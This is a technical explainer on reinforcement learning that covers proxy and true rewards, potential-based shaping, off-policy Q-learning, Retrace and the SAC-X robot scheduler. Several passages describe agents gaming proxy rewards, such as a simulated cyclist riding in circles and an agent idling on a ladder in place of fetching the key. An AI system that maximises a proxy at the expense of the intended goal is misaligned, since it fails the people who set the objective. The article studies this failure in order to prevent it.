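# Using proxy rewards only to guide exploration while learning from true rewards

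## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the separation of exploring from learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. This is difficult when rewards are rare. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that must open a box and place a block inside. The reward is easy to define, since a force sensor in the box can detect the block. But the arm must make a long sequence of correct movements before the sensor registers anything, and an arm that moves at random will almost never do so. Until then every attempt scores zero, even a near miss.

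Engineers commonly respond by adding a second signal that arrives more often, such as a few points for bringing the gripper close to the block. This signal is a proxy reward. It is easy to obtain and meant to help with the task, but it can also reward behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. For example, a gripper can collect points forever by hovering beside the block. The true reward is the signal that defines success, which here comes from the force sensor. An agent that maximises the proxy may do badly at the task. To avoid this, some designs use the proxy only to guide what data the agent collects, and train the final policy on the true reward alone.

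### States, policies and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state s (joint angles and the position of the block, for the arm), takes an action a (a motor command) and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves on to a new state s′. A policy π is the rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at a high expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

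J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

Two further quantities come up constantly. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. For an optimal policy the action values satisfy

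Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Many algorithms compute the right-hand side from their current estimates, treat it as a target, and reduce a loss that measures the gap between estimate and target. The reward enters learning at that point. In the box task r is zero for nearly every transition early in training, so nearly every target is just a discounted copy of another uninformed guess.

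### The two jobs of a reward

A reward function determines which behaviour is best, and during learning it also steers the agent towards some experiences and away from others. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes these as independent purposes that a designer can decouple. Bratman, Singh and colleagues had already drawn the distinction in *Strong Mitigation* (2012). They called the two roles evaluation and guidance, and objected that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them by using one function for both. In their formalism, the designer ranks behaviours by an objective reward and can build a different reward into the agent.

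*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how much the steering matters in a small experiment. A simulated bird searches a grid of nine cells for a worm, which lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. Eating the worm earns the true reward of 1, and a new worm then appears in another corridor. In one version the bird can perceive the worm only when it stands on the same cell, so it cannot plan a route. With the true reward alone, the agent ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 600. Sorg, Singh and Lewis then searched for the best mixture of the true reward and a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current state, and the agent with that mixture ate about 7,450. An agent with a proper memory of where it had already looked ate about 11,500.

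Success was measured the same way in all these runs, and only the reward guiding the agent differed. The best mixture weighted the recency bonus nearly seven times as heavily as the worm. The benefit of a separate guiding reward depends on the agent's limitations. In a version where the bird could see the worm, an agent able to plan eight or more steps ahead (enough to reach the worm from any cell) did as well with the true reward as with any other. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that an agent without computational limits doesn't need a separate reward. Practical agents have many limits, and in the box task the one that matters is that the agent has never seen the reward.

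The bird's bonus stayed in its reward permanently, so although its designers had separated the two jobs in principle, the agent still optimized a mix of the bonus and the true reward. A stricter separation uses two policies. The first collects data, and a proxy may shape it freely. The second, which is the final policy, learns from those data using only the true reward. Torne and colleagues, for example, ask people which of two states is nearer the goal. The answers determine where the robot explores but are not used to train the policy. Riedmiller and colleagues give their robot several simple side rewards, such as one for detecting a touch, and train a separate policy for each.

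### Three ways to use a proxy

The oldest and commonest way is to add the proxy to the true reward with a weight. Write H(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and λ for the weight. The agent then maximises J(π) + λH(π). Let π\* be an optimal policy for the true reward and π′ a worse one that scores higher on the proxy. The sum ranks π′ above π\* whenever

J(π′) + λH(π′) > J(π\*) + λH(π\*)

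which is the same as

λ [H(π′) − H(π\*)] > J(π\*) − J(π′)

So the optimum moves when the weighted gain in proxy return exceeds the loss in true return. A small λ makes this harder but does not rule it out, because the gain can be very large if the agent can collect the proxy reward repeatedly.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a rider gains 1 point by going forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw the same problem in training runs in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated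 cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Subtler errors than a missing penalty can also cause this failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with zero reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose a designer who wants to encourage progress changes the intermediate state's reward to M/20, and the wait in the common state lasts a hundred steps on average. Under the modified reward, the full cycle yields about M/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields M/20. The best policy for the modified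 reward therefore stays there and collects a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average that the environment allows. This failure requires a goal that the agent cannot revisit often and an intermediate state where it can stay, and many real tasks have both. Marklund and colleagues point to the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top rung of a ladder instead of fetching the key.

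There is evidence from robotics against leaving the proxy out entirely. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compared methods on 29 simulated robot tasks that come with hand-built proxies. Policies that learned from the true reward alone generally did worse than policies that learned from the proxy alone, even when judged by the true reward. The weighted sum did slightly worse than the proxy alone, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of choosing λ, since a weight that suits one task fails on another and finding the right one takes many training runs. The paper's own method automatically raises the weight on the true reward whenever the policy falls behind a second policy that pursues only the proxy. This gave a 62% chance of beating the proxy-only policy, and it coped well with bad proxies. Twelve graduate students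 wrote proxies for a cabinet-opening task, two of which had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and the method significantly beat proxy-only training on nine of the twelve. However, it isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum for the true reward, and the proxy is still part of what the policy maximises.

The second way to use a proxy does come with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add a term of the form

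F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The intuition is that the agent receives credit for moving to a better state and gives it back on leaving, so going round in circles brings no profit. In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each state on the way to the goal turn the step back from −1 into −4. A step forward and a step back now sum to −2, exactly what they cost before the designer intervened.

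Over a whole trajectory, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. The proof needs an infinite horizon or a final state that the agent never leaves. If an episode stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, and the policy influences which state the agent reaches at step T. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to get round this limit in 2015 by converting arbitrary rewards into potentials, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts.

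Preserving the optimal policy does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping term makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial action values come from the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, and how much it helps depends roughly on how good that guess is. Ng and colleagues reported substantial savings in learning time on small grid worlds, where distance to the goal gives a fair estimate of value. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over the true reward alone on the 29 robot tasks. They used each benchmark's step-by-step proxy as the potential. Such a proxy need not resemble a value function, so the choice of potential may partly explain the result.

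In the third use, the proxy affects only data collection. It can be used to reward the policy that collects the data, to select the states where exploration starts, or to select which of several policies acts next. The transitions go into a replay buffer, and the final policy trains on them using the true reward. This is called off-policy learning because one policy learns from data that another produced. The final policy's objective has no weight λ to tune, and the proxy does not have to be a potential difference.

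A design uses the proxy only to guide exploration if the proxy reward does not appear in the loss or the target that trains the final policy. The weighted sum fails this test. Potential-based shaping also fails, although there the proxy cancels out when policies are compared. The method of Lee and colleagues is a less obvious failure. Half of its trajectories come from a policy that maximises only the proxy reward, which looks like guided data collection, but the proxy reward is also part of the final policy's objective. A design can still pass if it uses the proxy reward to train a separate policy that collects data.

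### Task proxies and novelty bonuses

Much of the literature on exploration uses a different kind of extra reward, the novelty bonus, which the agent computes itself and receives for visiting unfamiliar states. Sorg and colleagues' recency bonus for the bird is an example. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that such bonuses often work very well on games where the reward is hard to find. On easier games, an agent given the bonus on top of the true reward keeps exploring even when the true reward is enough to learn from, and it ends up performing worse than an agent with no bonus.

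A novelty bonus spreads out the agent's visits, while a task proxy concentrates them. The novelty bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so the agent moves on. A task proxy such as closeness to the block gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first, so the agent keeps returning to states where the proxy is high. The novelty bonus doesn't depend on the task, so it can't be wrong about it, but in a large environment it leads the agent to spend most of its time in places that have nothing to do with the task, which Torne and colleagues call overexploration. A task proxy saves that time if it guides the agent toward the right states, but otherwise the agent gathers a great deal of experience in the wrong place.

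A proxy reward used only to guide exploration can still affect the final policy. Torne and colleagues claim that wrong feedback in their system at worst hampers exploration, while learning still converges to the optimal solution. Elsewhere in the same paper, they make a narrower claim, that the policy learns unbiased paths to the goals the agent has visited. If the proxy keeps the agent away from something it needed to see, the narrower claim can hold while the broader one fails. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis observe that the choice of the agent's reward changes the sequence of states it passes through, and therefore the return the designer receives. Taking the proxy out of the final policy's loss doesn't remove this effect, because the final policy still learns from the states the collecting policy reached.

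## Learning the true-reward policy from another policy's data

The final policy has to learn from actions that another policy chose, and the proxy influenced those choices. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this possible.

A robot begins each episode in a state called Start. The short route takes it straight to a state called Door, where one more action completes the task and earns the true reward of 1. The long route passes through a third state, Detour, before it reaches Door. No other step earns any true reward. The proxy pays 0.2 for the step from Start to Detour, perhaps because Detour is nearer the goal in a straight line. With γ = 0.9, the true action values at Start are

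Q(Start, short) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Q(Start, long) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

An agent that adds the proxy to the true reward values the long route at 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01, so it wrongly prefers that route. Suppose this agent collects the data, taking the long route in 95% of episodes and, because it sometimes acts at random, the short route in the other 5%.

### One update, step by step

The robot takes the long route from Start and arrives at Detour. The system stores the transition in the replay buffer with its true reward, which is 0. Designs differ in which rewards they store. Riedmiller and colleagues attach a list of rewards to each transition, one for every task. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) keep only the true reward in the data for the final policy, although the policy that collects the data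 also learns from a novelty bonus.

Later the learner draws this transition from the buffer and moves its estimate part of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the true reward as r and Detour as s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. If the best action at Detour has an estimated value of 0.5, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.2 for the long route rises to 0.225.

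This calculation uses neither the proxy's 0.2 nor the 95%. The collecting policy's action probabilities don't matter because Q(Start, long) is the value of the long route once the robot has taken it, and the environment determines where that action leads, whatever the reason for choosing it. Taking the long route more often updates that entry more often, but with the same target each time. The target is calculated as if the robot takes the best available action from the next state onwards, even if the collecting policy did something else.

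An on-policy algorithm would instead use the action that the collecting policy took next, and would learn the value of that policy's behaviour. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) write in *Convergence results for single-step on-policy reinforcement-learning algorithms* that off-policy algorithms, unlike on-policy ones, can at least conceptually separate exploration from control.

The two-route example is small enough to calculate by hand. The table starts with zeros, α is 0.1, every twentieth episode takes the short route, and the learner updates the table after each step. After 1,000 episodes, the estimates are 0.81 for the long route and 0.895 for the short one, which is still rising towards 0.9. Most of the updates to Door's value come from long-route episodes, and these also improve the short route's estimate.

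### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this works in general under certain conditions. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state–action pair. For every pair, the learning rates over its successive updates must satisfy

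α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the estimate move any distance from a bad starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A rate of 1/n on the n-th update, kept just below 1 at the start, meets both conditions. Every entry then converges to its optimal action value with probability 1.

The first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition and add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The 5% of episodes that take the short route satisfy it. If no episodes took that route, the theorem would not apply, and the route's estimate would stay at its initial value.

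Their proof uses a card game that also explains why the mixture of data doesn't matter. Each card records one transition, and the cards are stacked in the order the transitions occurred. To take an action in a state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin weighted by the card's learning rate. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card, moves to the next state on the card, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. The bottom card gives the initial estimates. Watkins and Dayan show that the table after n transitions contains exactly the optimal values of this game, and that the game approaches the real environment as the deck grows. A player who wants the short route skips the long-route cards, so extra ones do no harm.

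The transitions don't have to follow one another either, so a learner can draw them from a buffer in any order. But replay can't replace new attempts. Watkins and Dayan point out that replaying old transitions endlessly yields the best actions for the observed sample instead of for the environment. If a route succeeds half the time but the robot failed on all three of its attempts, more replay only makes the learner's estimate for that route converge to zero.

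According to Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, the 1992 proof implicitly assumed a fixed schedule of updates. This assumption rules out agents that choose what to try next based on their experience, including a collecting policy that learns from a proxy. Tsitsiklis proved convergence without it, and also allowed unbounded rewards as long as their variance is finite. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) gives the first machine-checked proof of convergence for data that arrive along a trajectory.

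Tsitsiklis requires choosing what to update before the outcome is known. A designer may therefore use a proxy to choose which actions the robot tries, but not which results to keep. Suppose an action earns a true reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.5. If the designer stores only the attempts that score well on the proxy, and those are mostly the successes, the estimate will approach 1, and the proxy will have biased the final policy even though it was never part of the target.

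### How long convergence takes

The theorem concerns the limit and gives no rate. Tsitsiklis left the rate as an open question, and later work has tied it to the state–action pair that the data contain least often. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes this pair as the information bottleneck. Write p for its share of the data and ε for the largest error allowed in any table entry. In the bound that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the main term for the number of transitions is, up to logarithmic factors,

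1 / ( p (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

A second term depends on the mixing time, which is how long it takes for the agent's state to become nearly independent of where it started. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) finds that this term hardly depends on ε, so the first term dominates when high accuracy is required. If the data cover all pairs about equally, 1/p is roughly the number of pairs.

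The proxy does not change what the learner converges to, but it can greatly delay convergence. The example has four pairs, so equal coverage would give 1/p = 4. With the 95/5 mixture, the short route accounts for about 1.7% of transitions and 1/p is about 59, which makes the main term about fifteen times as large. There is a similar delay in the hand calculation, where the learner begins to prefer the short route at episode 460 if one episode in twenty takes that route, but only at episode 2,200 if one in a hundred does.

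These bounds are pessimistic because they require accuracy for every action, including ones that no good policy would take. In the example, the learner already picks the right route once both estimates at Start are within 0.045 of the truth. The bounds are also optimistic, because they assume that the values are stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge with other representations, which include neural networks.

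### Longer returns and importance sampling

One-step targets also pass rewards back slowly. In the example, the reward reaches the estimate at Door in the first long-route episode, Detour in the second, and Start in the third. The delay can be much longer in the simulated robot tasks of Riedmiller and colleagues, where an episode lasts 360 steps. A learner can speed this up with multi-step returns, which use the rewards the agent received over many steps. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) notes that such returns quickly spread the benefits of exploration and work better with function approximators such as neural networks.

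But a long return depends on every action that the collecting policy took along the way, and the final policy might have acted differently. The collecting policy's probabilities now matter. Write μ for the collecting policy and π for the final one. Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying the return by the ratio

π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

for each later action. Actions that π favours more than μ does then count for more, and on average the result is what π would have obtained.

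The product of these ratios can have very high variance. Suppose that in every state π takes one of two actions with probability 0.9, while μ takes it with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3 for that action and 1/7 for the other. If μ takes π's more likely action ten times in a row, which happens about six times in a million, the weight is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If it takes the other action all ten times, the weight is below one hundred-millionth. Over ten steps, the weight has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 21,700. Nearly all sampled trajectories therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate, and a rare one dominates it.

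Munos and colleagues show that, if the importance sampling ratios are independent and identically distributed, the discounted sum of weights has finite variance over long horizons only if the variance of a single ratio is below 1/γ². At γ = 0.99 this limit is 1.02. A single ratio in the example has a variance of 1.71, so the variance of the sum is not finite. Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance, but *TBQ(σ)* (2019) notes that it introduces bias.

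Omitting the correction doesn't solve the problem when the two policies differ greatly. An earlier algorithm ignores the ratios and multiplies later terms by a constant λ between 0 and 1. Munos and colleagues report that its convergence guarantee requires λ < (1 − γ)/(γd), where d is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Here d is 1.2, so at γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.008, and even rewards two or three steps away would have almost no influence.

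### Retrace

Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Retrace, which truncates each ratio at 1. For a stored trajectory, it changes the estimate for the pair at time t in the direction of

ΔQ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (cₜ₊₁ cₜ₊₂ ⋯ cₖ) δₖ,  summed over k = t, t+1, t+2, …

δₖ = r(sₖ, aₖ) + γ E_π[Q(sₖ₊₁, ·)] − Q(sₖ, aₖ)

cᵢ = λ min( 1, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ) )

Each δₖ is the gap between a one-step target and the current estimate, with the next action averaged over the final policy. The first term is not reweighted, because the value of aₜ does not depend on how likely either policy was to choose it. With λ set to 1, ten favoured actions in a row now have a weight of 1 instead of 59,049. Each action that π would rarely take still reduces the weight of all later terms by a factor of seven.

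Modifying the ratios changes the speed and noise of learning but not the values at which it settles. When the estimates are correct for π, each δₖ averages to zero, and it still does when multiplied by any weight that depends only on earlier events and the current action. Munos and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies, each application of the expected update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. They also proved convergence to the optimal values when the algorithm learns from sampled trajectories and its policy becomes increasingly greedy, concentrating on the actions with the highest estimates. The second result requires infinitely many visits to every state and action and a technical condition on how the two policies relate.

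In tests on 60 Atari games, Retrace did much better than one-step Q-learning early in training and kept its lead. Among the algorithms compared, Retrace was best on 30 games and Tree-backup, an older method that weights each step by π(a | s) alone, was best on 15. The stored data came from earlier versions of the agent's own policy, which probably differed less from the policy being learned than a policy that pursues a proxy would.

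Retrace remains safe but learns slowly when the two policies differ greatly. If the final policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, the first different action in the data has a ratio of zero, and Retrace ignores everything after it. *TBQ(σ)* notes that Retrace is then identical to tree-backup and makes poor use of long returns. Even with less extreme policies, a small weight early in a trajectory reduces all the later ones, and *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that later steps cannot undo this. In the worst case, Retrace reduces to one-step updates. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that, in return, truncating the ratios removes a factor in the variance that would otherwise grow exponentially.

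Retrace needs the probability with which the collecting policy chose each action, so the system must record it or estimate it afterwards. The calculation still doesn't use the proxy reward. Riedmiller and colleagues use Retrace for all their policies. The formula in their paper has misprinted indices, so it applies a weight to the first action as well and takes the expected next value at the wrong state.

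### Policy gradients on another policy's data

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly. The simplest of these samples an action, observes the return, and raises the action's log-probability in proportion to that return. This follows the gradient of the expected return only if the policy being trained chose the actions, because the gradient is an average that weights each action by that policy's probabilities.

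Suppose the final policy currently takes each of the two routes half the time. On its own data, the gradient would favour the short route, whose return is 0.9 compared with 0.81 for the long route. But the long route appears nineteen times as often in the collected data, so an update that doesn't correct for this pushes the policy towards the long route. The policy stops changing when it takes the short route 5.5% of the time, against 5% in the data. It has then nearly copied the collecting policy, including the preference that came from the proxy, although it trained only on true rewards.

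Subtracting the average return from each episode's return fixes this case, but with three or more routes, the policy can still come to favor a common, fairly good route over a rare, better one. The proper correction is again the ratio, which multiplies short-route episodes by 0.5/0.05 = 10 and long-route episodes by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, restoring the right gradient. Schäfer and colleagues weight both the policy loss and the value loss of their on-policy algorithms this way, and they warn that the weights explode or vanish when one policy gives an action a probability near zero. Their ratio covers a single action, so it does not correct for how often the collecting policy reached each state. Their version of Q-learning needs no such weights.

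Riedmiller and colleagues avoid the ratio when they update the policy itself. They take a state from the buffer, draw a new action from the policy in training, and adjust the policy to raise the estimated value of such actions. This step doesn't directly use the collecting policy's actions, but that policy's data still determine which states are sampled and how accurate the value estimates are there.

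## Scheduled auxiliary control for robot tasks

An off-policy learner can learn from another policy's data, but those data have to include some successes. To get these successes, Riedmiller and colleagues developed Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X). The robot learns one policy for the true reward and one for each simple proxy reward, and it switches among these policies during each episode. Each proxy reward defines an auxiliary task.

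### One policy for each reward

In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to stack a small block on a larger one. The true reward is 1 at every time step in which the small block touches another object without touching the robot or the ground, and 0 otherwise. The arm also has thirteen auxiliary tasks. Two use the touch sensors in the fingers, where one rewards contact and the other rewards no contact. Two more reward moving a particular block at 3 millimetres per second or faster. The remaining nine reward spatial relations between the blocks, such as one being above the other or the two being within 10 centimetres of each other.

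Most of these rewards are much easier to earn than the stacking reward, and some have little to do with stacking. For example, the arm can earn the reward for avoiding contact by staying away from the blocks.

Since each stored transition includes a vector of all fourteen rewards, a single push provides data for every task. If the small block lands on the larger one while the arm is practising another task, the stacking entry is still 1. This works only if the system can compute every auxiliary reward for any state and action, which Riedmiller and colleagues assume.

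Each reward has its own policy, which they call an intention. Write θ for the parameters of all the intentions and Q_T for the action values under the reward of task T. Training maximises

L(θ) = L(θ; main) + L(θ; aux₁) + … + L(θ; aux_K)

L(θ; T) = Σ_B E[ Q_T(s, a) ],  with s from the states that intention B reached and a from intention T

The sum over B includes every intention, so the stacking intention trains on states that the arm reached while practising any of the tasks. This matters because the arm could be almost anywhere when the stacking intention takes over. An intention trained only on states it reached itself might fail whenever the previous one left the arm in an unfamiliar position.

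Each task has its own action values, and Retrace updates them using only that task's entry in the reward vector.

### The scheduler

Each episode lasts 360 steps, or 18 seconds of simulated time. A scheduler picks one intention at the start and another after 180 steps. Riedmiller and colleagues tested two schedulers. The simpler one, SAC-U, picks intentions uniformly at random. This works better than one might expect because each intention starts where the last one stopped. For example, an intention that moves a block leaves the hand beside it, which makes it much easier for an intention that lifts blocks to earn reward.

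The other scheduler, SAC-Q, learns which sequences of intentions lead to true reward. It keeps a table of estimates G(T₀, …, T_h). Each entry is the average true return from the moment the scheduler chose task T_h until the end of the episode, given its earlier choices. It then picks the next task with probability

P(T_h | T₀, …, T_{h−1}) = exp( G(T₀, …, T_h) / η ) / Σ_T exp( G(T₀, …, T_{h−1}, T) / η )

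This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature η. Suppose there are two candidates, with estimates of 20 and 10. The scheduler picks the better one 52% of the time at η = 100, 73% of the time at η = 10, and almost always at η = 1. As η approaches zero, the scheduler becomes greedy and always picks the highest estimate. The paper mistakenly gives this limit as η going to infinity, which would make every choice equally likely.

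The averages cover only the last 50 trajectories because the intentions keep changing during training. This changes the chance that any one of them leads to a stack, so old results soon become misleading. With fourteen tasks and two choices per episode, the table has 14 + 14² = 210 entries. Its entries depend on the earlier choices but not on the state of the arm, so the scheduler can't account for, say, the first intention failing to move the block.

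The table starts with zeros, which makes all choices equally likely, so SAC-Q behaves like SAC-U until the arm first earns the true reward. After that, the true reward also influences which data the arm collects, and auxiliary tasks that don't lead to it get fewer turns. In the stacking experiment, SAC-Q gave few turns to several of them, including moving the larger block, and learned to stack sooner than SAC-U. By the end of training, the sequence with the highest estimate was the stacking intention twice in a row, so the scheduler favoured the final policy. A learned scheduler can limit how long a poor auxiliary task distorts the data, provided the tasks together produce a first success.

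### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Riedmiller and colleagues ran 36 simulated arms in parallel and repeated each simulated experiment with five random seeds. SAC-U stacked the blocks well after about 5,000 episodes per arm, or 180,000 in total, which is more than 37 days of simulated time. SAC-Q learned faster and performed slightly better at the end. It also learned the task, though more slowly, from two camera images instead of exact block positions.

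They compared these results with two alternatives. DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, trained on the stacking reward alone and never learned the task. The second trained all the intentions but let only the stacking intention act. It succeeded occasionally in the first half of training and learned the task late, with much more variation between runs.

The learned scheduler made a larger difference on harder tasks. When a banana-shaped object replaced the small block, both schedulers succeeded with the same auxiliary tasks, but SAC-Q had a clearer advantage. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that stacking the banana takes careful fine-tuning, and that SAC-Q spends more time on it.

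The hardest experiment was a clean-up task with two blocks and a lidded box. It had fifteen auxiliary tasks and four external ones: opening the box, putting each of the two blocks inside, and putting both inside. The last of these gave a reward only once both blocks were in the box. SAC-Q learned all four external tasks. SAC-U learned to put a single block in the box but not both, and the other methods failed. SAC-U may have fallen short partly because a scheduler that picks evenly among nineteen intentions runs the hardest one in only about 10% of episodes.

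On a real arm, SAC-Q learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or roughly 10 hours. The trained policy then succeeded in all of about 50 trials. SAC-Q also learned to bring the block to given locations, sometimes by dragging or pushing it with one finger, and to correct the position of badly placed blocks. To save time, Riedmiller and colleagues had simplified the controls from nine joint velocities to four commands. The rewards were also less sparse than in simulation. According to the appendix, the arm received partial credit for raising the block less than the required 7.5 centimetres, and the reward for approaching the block grew as the hand came closer. The real-arm result is therefore weaker evidence about learning from rare rewards than the simulation results are.

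Riedmiller and colleagues motivate SAC-X by claiming that a shaped reward, one with hand-built guidance added, inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find. They did not test this claim, since neither the main text nor the appendix compares SAC-X with a policy trained on a shaped reward, and DDPG had no proxy reward. The experiments show that an agent can find rare rewards by scheduling auxiliary tasks, but they don't measure how much bias this avoids.

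### Leakage through shared network layers

The auxiliary rewards can also affect the final policy through shared network weights, as well as through the training data. In SAC-X, all intentions share the first two layers of one neural network, each with 200 units, and each intention has its own smaller set of layers on top, called a head. The action-value networks have the same structure but wider layers. Each head learns only from its own task, while gradients from all the tasks update the shared layers.

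In the variant where only the stacking intention acts, the auxiliary policies collect no data, yet the arm eventually learned to stack. Riedmiller and colleagues presume that the layers shared between the policies biased the arm's behaviour towards touching and lifting the block. Strictly speaking, SAC-X doesn't use the proxies only to guide exploration, because the loss that trains the shared part of the final policy includes the auxiliary tasks.

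Whether this causes lasting bias depends on the size of the shared layers. If a single set of weights can serve every task as well as separate networks would, maximising the sum also maximises each term, and the stacking policy loses nothing at the optimum. If the layers are too small, the weights that maximise the sum may earn less true reward on stacking than a separate network would. A designer can remove this source of bias by giving the final policy its own network. Riedmiller and colleagues tried other network structures but don't report a run with separate networks, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown.

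An earlier system suggests that sharing layers between policies can make a large difference. In *The Intentional Unintentional Agent*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated fist to push coloured blocks around a table. Only one policy acted, usually the one for the hardest task, and the others learned from its data. The additional rewards could therefore help that policy only through the layers it shared with the other policies. The agent learned to bring a red and a blue block together much faster when it trained on 18 tasks than on that task alone. On a harder task, pushing three blocks to a corner pad, an agent trained on a single task failed completely, while agents trained on 7 and 43 tasks succeeded.

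In this case the leakage was beneficial, even though some of the eighteen tasks had opposite goals, such as bringing the red and blue blocks together and keeping them far apart. This is probably because both goals need the same information about where the blocks are and how they move when pushed, and the separate heads can use it in opposite ways. That makes sharing less risky than adding the rewards together, which would make opposite goals cancel. But the tasks of Cabi and colleagues were also nested, since the fist has to approach a block before it can bring two together. Less closely related tasks might help less.

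Cabi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about scheduling. They tried acting with a random mixture of policies, switching after each success, and choosing policies by their estimated values, but none of these worked as well as always following a policy for one of the hardest tasks. Policies for easy tasks filled the replay buffer mostly with experience of those tasks, and the agent then failed to explore. Riedmiller and colleagues found the opposite when they tested an unscheduled variant on stacking. The robots, tasks and algorithms all differed, so it is unclear from the two papers when scheduling is worthwhile. A learned scheduler addresses the problem that Cabi and colleagues describe, because it moves away from easy tasks that earn no true reward.

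### Auxiliary rewards from raw sensors

The auxiliary tasks in SAC-X still require a designer who knows which objects matter and a system that can locate them. Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, tried to reduce this effort. They start from a single sensor reading z, such as a touch signal or a joint angle, and reward the arm either for bringing it close to a target ẑ or for changing it in a chosen direction:

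r_target = 1 − |z_t − ẑ| / (z_max − z_min)

r_change = ± (z_t − z_{t−1}) / (z_max − z_min)

For camera images, z is the average position, along one image axis, of the pixels in a certain colour range. An arm usually learns to move this average by pushing the coloured block, although the reward is not defined in terms of a block.

With four such rewards, 64 simulated arms learned to lift a block from camera images and the arm's own joint and force sensors. They lifted it deliberately after about 2,000 episodes each and reached their final performance after about 4,000. Without auxiliary tasks, they never learned to lift it. One of the four rewards, for moving the block down, was of little use because the block usually lay at the bottom of the basket already, but it did not prevent success. Stacking took about 20,000 episodes per arm.

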